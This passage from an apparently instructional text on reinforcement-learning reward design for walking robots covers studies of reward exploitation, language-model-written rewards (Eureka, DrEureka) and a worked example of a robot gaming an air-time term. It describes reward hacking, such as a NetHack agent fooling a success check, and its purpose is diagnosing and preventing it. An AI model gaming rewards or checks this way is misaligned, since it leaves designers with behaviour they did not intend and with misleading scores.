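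In the table, wrong weights appear less dangerous than wrong quantities, but four proxies are too few to be sure, and the table may undercount the harmful cases. When Pan and colleagues underweighted smooth movement in the Atari game, they recorded no harm from larger networks. But when they trained for longer on a reward with this fault, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

Other kinds of capability also lowered the true reward. In the traffic task, finer control over acceleration lowered it while leaving the proxy reward about the same. In the epidemic task, more accurate information about infections lowered it slightly. The proxy and true rewards were usually still positively correlated, so a designer can't rule out exploitation by checking that the two tend to rise together.

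Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their choices with those of a trusted policy. One detector rated a bad policy as more suspect than an acceptable one 89% of the time in its best task but only 45% in its worst, which is no better than guessing.

Later cases partly support the idea that more capable agents are more likely to exploit a flawed reward. In one test in *NetHack*, a dungeon game, a policy has to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down. Klissarov and colleagues (2024) added a reward learned from a language model's judgements of progress, and the policy reached a 40% success rate by exploiting a flaw in the game's check for success. It stayed on the top level and ate a mould that causes hallucinations, which made monsters change their appearance at random. Whenever a monster next to the player looked like the Oracle, the check recorded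 a success. Earlier algorithms had not found this loophole, and the researchers suspect that theirs did because it explored more effectively.

In *Minecraft*, by contrast, a more skilled policy was less prone to exploiting a faulty reward. The reward mistakenly counted items that appeared in the player's inventory without having been made. A policy trained first on a broad collection of human play exploited this fault and never learned to make a pickaxe. Another policy, trained first on the opening minutes of human games, already knew how to make the basic tools and did not exploit the fault. Real tools lead to further rewards that the false items do not, so a policy that can already make them gains little from the shortcut. The same remedy might work for the flipped brick, since Popov and colleagues found that simpler rewards were enough to teach stacking when some episodes began with the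 brick already in the gripper.

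## Revising and testing a reward function

Designers usually revise a whole reward function by trial and error, as they do when choosing its weights. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 people who had written a reward function in the previous year, half of them for a robot. Twenty-two of the 24 had refined it by trial and error, and seven had changed it to close a loophole they had seen the policy exploit. This suggests that exploitation is fairly common, though the figure excludes loopholes that nobody noticed.

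Trial and error corrects only the behaviour that the latest policy shows. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a simulated grid where a robot should visit every tomato plant, but a faulty reward function also rewards it for standing at a sprinkler. The trained policy stayed near the sprinkler. Each round of automatic correction changed the reward only for that area, so the robot never explored the plants elsewhere and its performance did not improve. The same kind of correction worked well on robot tasks where the first reward already led to real progress.

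### Thirty designers and a simple task

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people an hour each to design a reward for a simple task. All had studied or used reinforcement learning. Seventeen were doctoral students, seven were advanced undergraduates, five were research master's students and one was a postdoctoral researcher. The task takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again. The task metric is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. Each participant set four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, and chose the learning algorithm and its settings.

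When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards led to the right behaviour, but only 14 still did when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants (53%) had written a reward that ranked a worse behaviour above the best one in at least some layouts.

Most participants (83%) chose reward values by judging how good each situation was. One of them gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and never eat, even though each value looks sensible on its own. If the food is nine steps away, a successful trip earns 2.7 points on the way there and about 10 points for eating until thirst returns, then loses 9 points on the way back, when the agent is both hungry and thirsty. The total is 3.7 points in 28 steps. Staying at the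 water for 28 steps earns about 5 points, even if the agent is thirsty a tenth of the time. Only 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards add up over time.

A reward can also work with one learning algorithm and fail with another, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting. Participants tried about four rewards each before submitting one, and the team retrained agents on all of these rewards with three standard algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one algorithm. In one case, the discarded reward kept the agent fed for an average of 28 steps per episode, and the submitted one for 0.2. The submitted reward used values up to 100 instead of 1. This may explain the failure, because larger values can disrupt learning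 in an algorithm whose settings suit small rewards, even though they don't in themselves change which policy is best.

The 68% is a generous count. A discarded reward only had to do better with one of the three algorithms, by a margin of four fed steps per episode, and the test ignored the algorithm settings the participant had chosen.

A larger computer experiment supports the finding more strongly. The team ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents did on the task metric during training, then changed one setting and ranked them again. They scored agreement between the rankings on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Agreement was 0.07 when the discount factor changed from 0.99 to 0.8. The discount factor affects which policy is best, so some disagreement is natural. But agreement was only 0.11 when the learning rate changed, which affects only how the agent learns.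 Agreement between rankings from different algorithms, measured on a smaller set of 107 rewards, ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

This was one toy task, and a walking robot may behave differently. Still, reward weights tuned for the 15 kg robot with one algorithm may not suit another algorithm. A comparison between two algorithms also favours the one the designer used to tune the reward.

### Rewards written by a language model

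A language model can do much of this trial and error automatically. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had GPT-4 write rewards as computer code and revise them in a loop:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward. It writes 16 reward functions.
2. A standard algorithm trains a policy on each of them.
3. The program scores every policy on a task metric that a person has written.
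4. It selects the best reward and lists how the metric and each reward term changed during training.
5. GPT-4 receives that reward and the list, and writes 16 revised versions. It can change a weight, rewrite a term or add a new one.

The team ran five searches of five rounds each per task, for a total of up to 400 training runs per task. They tested the method on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, including four-legged robots, arms and hands. According to the abstract, Eureka outperformed expert-written rewards on 83% of the tasks. In the detailed results, it matched or beat them on 24 of the 29 tasks, which is also 83%, so the abstract's figure seems to include ties.

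The comparison also sets the best of several hundred Eureka rewards against a single human reward for each task. But the training settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which probably put Eureka at a disadvantage.

When GPT-4 received only the task score, without the values of the separate reward terms, the average result on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%. Two rounds of 16 rewards gave better results than 32 rewards written at once, so revision helped even when the number of attempts was the same. Starting the search from a human reward gave better results on every task tested than either the human reward alone or the ordinary search. Ma and colleagues suggest that people generally know which quantities matter but are less good at turning them into a reward.

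The search can leave a faulty term in place if the fault doesn't lower the task score. In one example from the paper, GPT-4 added a penalty for spinning an object too fast. As printed, the penalty above 0.5 radians per second is

$$0.2\,e^{-5(\omega-0.5)}$$

where $\omega$ is the object's spin. At 0.6 radians per second it subtracts 0.12 points, but at 1.5 it subtracts only 0.001. The penalty therefore discourages slow spinning and almost ignores fast spinning.

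Eureka also depends on a metric that measures what people want. When the team taught a simulated humanoid to run, they replaced the automatic summary with a person's written comments on its gait. The new policy ran somewhat slower, but a large majority of 20 people preferred it in a blind comparison of videos. The original metric did not measure the stability they valued.

In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) let language models devise the metric as well as the reward, from a written description of the system and its goal. They report results as good as Eureka's or better, but found that the average candidate reward fails, so several searches are needed to find a good one. Their approach saves work but removes an independent check. If a model wrongly interprets "walk efficiently" as "use little power", it can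 write a reward for standing still and a metric that gives standing still a high score.

### Asking for safety in the prompt

A simulated robot can often improve its score by overworking its motors. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) point out that a search that selects reward functions by that score will tend to reject those with torque penalties or other safety terms. A person could add those terms afterwards, but a penalty too large for the existing reward would make the robot overcautious. The team instead told GPT-4 from the start to include terms for stability, smoothness and other desirable features of the task, so that the search could balance them with the other terms.

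They then used the resulting policy to decide how much to vary the simulated physics. They changed one property at a time, such as friction or the robot's mass, and recorded the range in which the policy still succeeded. GPT-4 proposed 16 sets of narrower ranges within those limits, and the team trained a new policy for each set.

The task was to run at 2 m/s on a physical Go1. The table shows the results on a 5 m track.

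| Training set-up | Average speed | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka, no safety instruction or varied physics | 0 m/s | 0 m |
| Safety instruction, no varied physics | 1.21 m/s | 4.17 m |
| Safety instruction and varied physics, average of 16 | 1.66 m/s | 4.64 m |
| Safety instruction and varied physics, best of 16 | 1.83 m/s | 5.00 m |
| Human-written reward and physics ranges | 1.32 m/s | 4.17 m |

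The first two rows both use fixed physics, so the difference between them probably comes from the reward. Varying the physics increased the speed further. The average of the 16 policies is a fairer comparison with the human-designed policy than the best one, because the team had no reliable way to pick the best in simulation and found it by testing all 16 on the robot. The human-designed policy had also learned to run at many speeds, not only 2 m/s.

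Asking for safety did not make every policy safe. When GPT-4 had to choose the physics ranges without the measured limits, 15 of the 16 policies moved jerkily and dangerously on the physical robot, often triggering its automatic power cut-off immediately. These policies used the same reward as the successful ones, so a good reward doesn't protect the hardware if the simulation is wrong.

### How generated rewards fail

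*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines why a language model's first attempt at a reward function often goes wrong. Its main tests used grid puzzles, such as one where an agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. With rewards that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in one attempt, agents solved this puzzle 58% of the time on average. The standard deviation was 47 percentage points, so most rewards worked either well or hardly at all.

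The most damaging fault was a small reward for an easy action. One generated function gave 0.02 points for every step forward, so the agent walked in circles to collect points and solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time. Other functions used the wrong number for an action or relied on information that the simulator didn't provide. These coding errors disappeared when the prompt fully described the simulator, so they are easier to prevent than a badly chosen incentive.

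Wang and colleagues then trained each agent briefly, reported the likely fault to the model and asked for a revision. Success on the puzzle rose to 98%. On a harder puzzle, it rose from 31% to 87%. Much of the benefit came from a list of common mistakes in the prompt rather than from the diagnosis of the particular reward:

| Information given for the revision | Key and door puzzle | Harder puzzle |
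|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 69% | 12% |
| Scores and a list of common mistakes | 88% | 71% |
| Scores, the list and a diagnosis | 98% | 87% |

The differences between the last two rows could be due to chance. In a stricter test, Wang and colleagues put the list in the first prompt too and compared one attempt with repeated revision. They used three language models on two puzzles, and none of the six comparisons showed a reliable benefit from revision.

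Their automatic check flags exploitation when the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%. It sometimes raised a false alarm when an agent was still learning. On the harder puzzle, switching it off raised success from 71% to 100%, though with only three training runs per setting. The check also failed on simulated running, where no single event counts as success, and a version adapted to such tasks brought no robust improvement. A designer of walking robots can use the same idea but needs a suitable task metric, such as distance covered.

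### Tests before and during training

The first test needs no training. The designer scripts short movements or records them from earlier policies, ranks them from best to worst, and only then calculates the return of each and compares the two orders. For the 15 kg robot, the set might include a steady walk, a slower walk, standing still, dragging a foot and falling after one second. It should also include past exploits, such as moving in circles, and pairs of movements that test the implied accident rate and the exchange rate between speed and power.

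Ten movements give 45 pairs to compare, and each pair that the reward ranks in the wrong order points to a specific fault. Two clips of an object spinning at 0.6 and 1.5 radians per second would have exposed the reversed penalty in the Eureka example. In the survey by Booth and colleagues, only 2 of the 24 designers had scored example movements. The test misses any exploit the designer hasn't thought of. It also can't show whether a policy will learn from the reward, so the sparse reward for covering 20 m would pass.

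During training, the designer should log every reward term separately, in points per second after weighting, because a rise in one term can hide a fall in another. It also helps to log the raw quantities, including those the reward leaves out, and to record peaks as well as averages. An average torque of 8 newton-metres looks harmless even if one motor reaches its limit at every step. The logs show which term changed but not always why, and they can't reveal problems in quantities that nobody measured.

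The logs should also include a task metric that is not used in training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends recording it separately from the reward and gives the example of a drone that earns reward for coverage by hovering near users while its battery runs dangerously low. For the walking robot, the timed 20 m course and the energy used per metre can serve as the metric.

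A metric loses some of its independence once the designer uses it to choose among many policies. Suppose 16 policies all have a true success rate of 80%, and each gets 20 trials. There is a 68% chance that at least one will succeed in 19 or more trials and appear to be at least 95% reliable. The designer should therefore test the chosen policy again in new trials. Even then, the metric will miss problems it doesn't measure, such as a robot stamping loudly as it walks the full 20 m.

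To find out what each term does, the designer removes one at a time, retrains and compares the task metric. With ten terms and three training runs per version, this takes 33 runs including the full reward, or 11 hours at 20 minutes each. If removing a term changes nothing in any run, the designer can probably leave it out, unless another term does the same job. For example, removing either of two smoothness penalties may have no visible effect because the other still prevents vibration, but removing both would make the robot shake. The result may also depend on the learning algorithm, as it did for whole rewards in the grid experiment.

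The designer should then watch the episodes with the highest total reward, since training makes similar behaviour more common. Episodes that score highest on each single term are also worth watching, as are those with a high reward but a poor task result. If a learned model provides the reward, the designer should also check successful episodes with low scores. Lee and colleagues found that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks to a failed attempt that ended with a toy monkey still held above a towel, but 2 out of 5 to a successful attempt to open a drawer.

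A designer who watches only the highest-reward episodes can miss rare accidents, because accidents usually lower an episode's reward. Video also doesn't show heat or contact force. If every episode contains the same exploit, comparing episodes won't reveal it, so the designer has to compare the robot's movement with the intended task.

### Tests of the trained policy

A policy that does well in training must also cope with different ground, loads and friction. In the grid study, 83% of the rewards worked in the easy layout but only 47% worked in every layout, so easy conditions can hide a fault in the reward itself. The designer can change one condition at a time until the policy fails, as Ma and colleagues did to set the physics ranges for the Go1. They also tested the physical robot on artificial grass, on a pavement and with socks on its feet.

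Testing five levels each of slope, load and friction takes 13 settings if the designer varies one factor at a time from a baseline, but 125 if the designer tests every combination. A robot may manage a ramp, a 3 kg load and a wet floor separately but fall when it meets all three, and the shorter test can miss this. Neither test reveals faults in the simulator.

The designer can measure energy use on the physical robot by recording the current and voltage at the battery. If the 15 kg robot draws 6 amperes at 25 volts, it uses 150 watts. A 100 m walk at 1 m/s then takes 4.2 watt-hours, about 1% of a 400 watt-hour battery, which is too little to read reliably from a charge indicator. To compare two policies, the designer should test both on the same course, with the same load and warm motors, and compare energy per metre rather than power. Battery measurements don't show whether one motor is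 close to overheating.

Hardware tests should start slowly and with limited force. The robot might first hang in a loose harness and step at 0.3 m/s, then walk on the floor at that speed, and go on to 0.6 and 1 m/s only if torque, temperature and impacts stay within set limits. The 15 kg robot has 0.7 joules of kinetic energy at 0.3 m/s and 7.5 at 1 m/s, so mistakes at the lower speed do less damage. When Ma and colleagues tested the Go1 on a yoga ball, they strapped it loosely to a person at the centre of the room who could support it if it fell.

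These precautions affect the results. A harness can carry some of the robot's weight, and a low torque limit can cause a fall by preventing a quick recovery step. The robot may also use a different gait at 0.3 m/s than at 1 m/s, so passing at the lower speed is weak evidence that it will pass at the higher one. A few dozen successful runs can't rule out a rare accident at any speed.

Developers need to repeat the same tests after every change to the reward or the training set-up, because a new term can undo an earlier improvement. Retesting matters even more for robots that keep learning after they go into service. In *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) propose that each update should pass a safety check before it takes effect, and that developers should track a safety-regression rate. They found that existing systems don't explicitly prevent an update from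 removing a safety-critical ability.

### Why the reward rose while the robot covered less ground

Suppose the 15 kg robot drags its toes. To make it lift its feet, the designer keeps five of the six terms used for the A1, drops the one for work, and adds a reward for time in the air. For each raised foot, the robot earns 0.2*t* points per second, where *t* is the number of seconds since that foot left the ground. Total reward rises throughout training, but the robot covers less and less ground in its 20-second episodes. The table shows the average of each term in points per second.

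| Logged quantity | Update 500 | Update 1,000 | Update 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance covered | 19 m | 8 m | 0 m |
| Total reward | 1.89 | 3.12 | 3.26 |
| Forward speed | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Sideways speed | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Turning rate | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Vertical speed | −0.08 | −0.18 | 0 |
| Roll and pitch rates | −0.05 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Time in the air | 0.05 | 2.02 | 2.00 |

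The reward for forward speed has fallen by 0.73 points a second, while the reward for time in the air has risen by 1.95. No other term has changed by more than about 0.1 between the first and last columns, so the new term is the likely cause.

Ordinary steps could not earn 2 points a second from the air-time term. In the trot at update 500, each foot is in the air for 0.25 seconds of every half-second cycle, and all four feet together earn 0.05 points a second. The designer therefore splits the term by foot and finds that at update 1,500 the front left foot earns 2.00 points a second and the other three earn nothing. That foot stays up for the whole episode, so its air time averages 10 seconds, which at a weight of 0.2 gives 2 points a second. The video confirms this, showing that the robot first limped on three legs and then stopped walking. It stopped because standing on three legs avoids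 the penalties for bobbing and rocking.

Raising the weight on forward speed from 0.75 to 3 would make the robot walk again, because the trot would earn 4.12 points a second and standing on three legs only 3.30. But a three-legged gait as fast and steady as the trot would earn almost 2 points more than the trot at any weight on speed, so the robot would still gain by keeping the foot up if it could learn to walk that way.

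The fault is that the reward for a raised foot grows without limit. The reward should drop to zero once a foot has been up for 0.3 seconds, so that a raised foot earns at most 0.009 points before it lands. Capping the counted air time at 0.3 seconds would not be enough, because a foot that never lands would still earn 0.06 points a second, slightly more than all four feet together earn in the trot.

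Before retraining, the designer scores the same behaviours with the corrected formula. The trot still earns 1.89 points a second, while standing on three legs earns 1.26, so the reward now ranks them correctly. The same comparison would have revealed the fault before the first training run if the designer had thought to include a three-legged stand.

The robot may still drag its toes with the corrected term, because each foot now earns only 0.0125 points a second for stepping properly, too little to outweigh much extra effort. If the term's weight were ten times larger, each foot would earn 0.125 points a second and the trot would earn 2.34 in total. Marching on the spot would also collect the full reward for time in the air, but if it involved as much bobbing and rocking as the trot, it would earn only 1.63 in total. The designer can add marching on the spot to the list of test movements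 and train again.
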